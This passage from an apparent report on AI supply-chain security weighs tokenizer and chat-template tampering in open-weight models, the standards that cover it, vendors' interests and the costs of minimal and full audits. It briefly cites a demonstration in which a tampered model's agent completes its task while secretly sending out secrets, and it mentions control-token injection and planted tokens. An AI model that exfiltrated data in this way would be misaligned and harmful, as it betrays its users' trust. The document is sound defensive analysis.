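### What standards and official guidance cover

General guidance on AI supply chains already supports the simplest checks. OWASP asks for file signing, hash validation and publisher verification, according to SC Media. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) calls for provenance tracking, a record of where components came from and how they changed. This advice would cover the tokenizer if applied to every file in a model package, but an organization that interpreted "model" as only the weights could follow it and leave the tokenizer unchecked.

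MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalog of attacks on AI systems, lists "model configurations and parameters" among the artifacts an attacker may seek. A tokenizer file would fit that description. The catalog also warns that business processes "can look fine" after an attacker alters them, which matches HiddenLayer's demonstration of an agent that completes its task while sending out secrets.

ATLAS labels its techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized. On the public evidence, malicious chat templates would now count as realized and tokenizer tampering as demonstrated. An organization that sets priorities by these labels would reasonably examine chat templates before tokenizers.

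Some guidance mentions tokenizers specifically. The Open Source Security Foundation's signing specification, described in the previous section, includes the tokenizer among the files a publisher can sign. NVIDIA advises developers to "strongly version and audit tokenizers and other artifacts".

A bill of materials, which lists the components of a software product, could make these checks routine. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record a hash for each file. An entry with only the model's name would be much less useful, because a copy with an altered tokenizer has the same name. To cover tokenizer tampering, the list should include separate hashes for the tokenizer and chat template files, or a hash of the whole GGUF file.

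### Who recommends audits

Many of the strongest recommendations come from companies that sell security products or advice. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, wants developers to treat the tokenizer as part of their trusted code. In a Dark Reading article that Blizine (2026) reposted, Divyanshu describes the problem as "treating it as configuration". In the same article, HiddenLayer's Kasimir Schulz usefully limits his company's advice by saying that checksums and signatures work if someone has already shown the model to be safe.

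Holmes, whose employer sells consulting on supply-chain security, calls verification of signed models the only control that addresses tokenizer tampering at its source. In HiddenLayer's demonstration, the substituted command appeared in the model's reply, although Holmes writes that the attacks leave no visible sign for the user. Verma and Zhang, whose employer sells security software, make a broader case that includes accidental changes and higher running costs.

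Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* similarly argues that people can inspect chat templates but don't yet treat them as code that matters for security. The November attacks support that view. Hodgkinson's employer also has an interest, since he used Splunk's software for his analysis, but he reported that the templates he examined were harmless. That result is easier to trust from a vendor because it gives customers less reason to worry.

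NVIDIA's position is different because its main business is AI hardware and related software. Its security testers are also open about how much access an attacker would need. Stokel-Walker reports that NVIDIA has purchased Hugging Face, so the company could address the problem directly by comparing tokenizers across the hub, which Hugging Face could do far more easily than its users can.

These interests are a reason to be cautious about claims that the danger is urgent, since the evidence for urgency is much weaker than the evidence for the technical findings. They don't make those findings wrong, and anyone can confirm that changing a vocabulary entry changes the decoded text.

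### A minimal audit and a full one

A minimal audit needs only files and ordinary software. The auditor chooses a fixed version of the model, verifies its signature or hashes, and compares the tokenizer and chat template with the publisher's. The audit should also test whether text can produce control tokens. That test takes little work, and its benefit is the best documented of any check, since every tokenizer in Yang and colleagues' audit had the problem. The software that loads the model should verify the hashes again each time.

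A full audit adds tests of the model itself. The times in the table are rough estimates for one model.

| | Minimal audit | Full audit |
|---|---|---|
| Added work | Hashes or signatures, file comparison, control-token test | Embedding scan, safety evaluation with logged token IDs, tests for planted tokens after a transplant |
| Time | Minutes once automated, longer if someone must review differences | Hours to days |
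| Equipment | An ordinary computer and a trusted copy of the files | Enough processors to run the model many times |
| Main benefit | Finds altered files, some conversion faults and text that can become a control token | Also finds under-trained tokens, some planted tokens and changes in refusals |
| Main limit | Can't show how the model behaves, and needs an original for comparison | May miss a remapped word that the test prompts don't use |
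| Most useful to | Anyone who runs an open-weight model | Companies that serve the public, run agents with powerful tools or change a model's vocabulary |

The main hidden burden of the minimal version is the time it takes to review mismatches. Hodgkinson compared the template shown in each repository with the one inside the GGUF file and found that the mismatches generally had innocent explanations, such as support for a different program. Tokenizer comparisons will produce similar false alarms. An organization can reduce them by using the publisher's own release and reviewing only what changes between versions.

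A simple calculation shows how differently the two audits depend on the risk of tampering. Let *p* be the chance that someone has altered the file, *d* the chance that the audit detects it, *L* the loss it would prevent and *c* its cost. The audit pays for itself if

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*

The value of *p* for tokenizers is unknown. Suppose it equals the share of GGUF repositories that Düzgün found to be malicious, which is 5 in 226,310, or about 1 in 45,000. If detection is certain, a $1 check is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds about $45,000. The theft of a company's passwords could easily cost that much. A full audit at $5,000 is worthwhile only when the possible loss exceeds about $226 million.

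Both costs are assumptions, and the risk varies a lot: it should be lower than 1 in 45,000 for a release from an established publisher and higher for an "uncensored" model from a new account. Even so, the calculation makes a full audit hard to justify by the threat of tampering alone.

However, a full audit can also reveal conversion faults like those in the Llama 3 files. A company that relies on a model's refusals should test them before release anyway, and using the tokenizer that users will receive adds little work to those tests. The risk of planted tokens gives developers who transplant vocabulary another reason to test the finished model.
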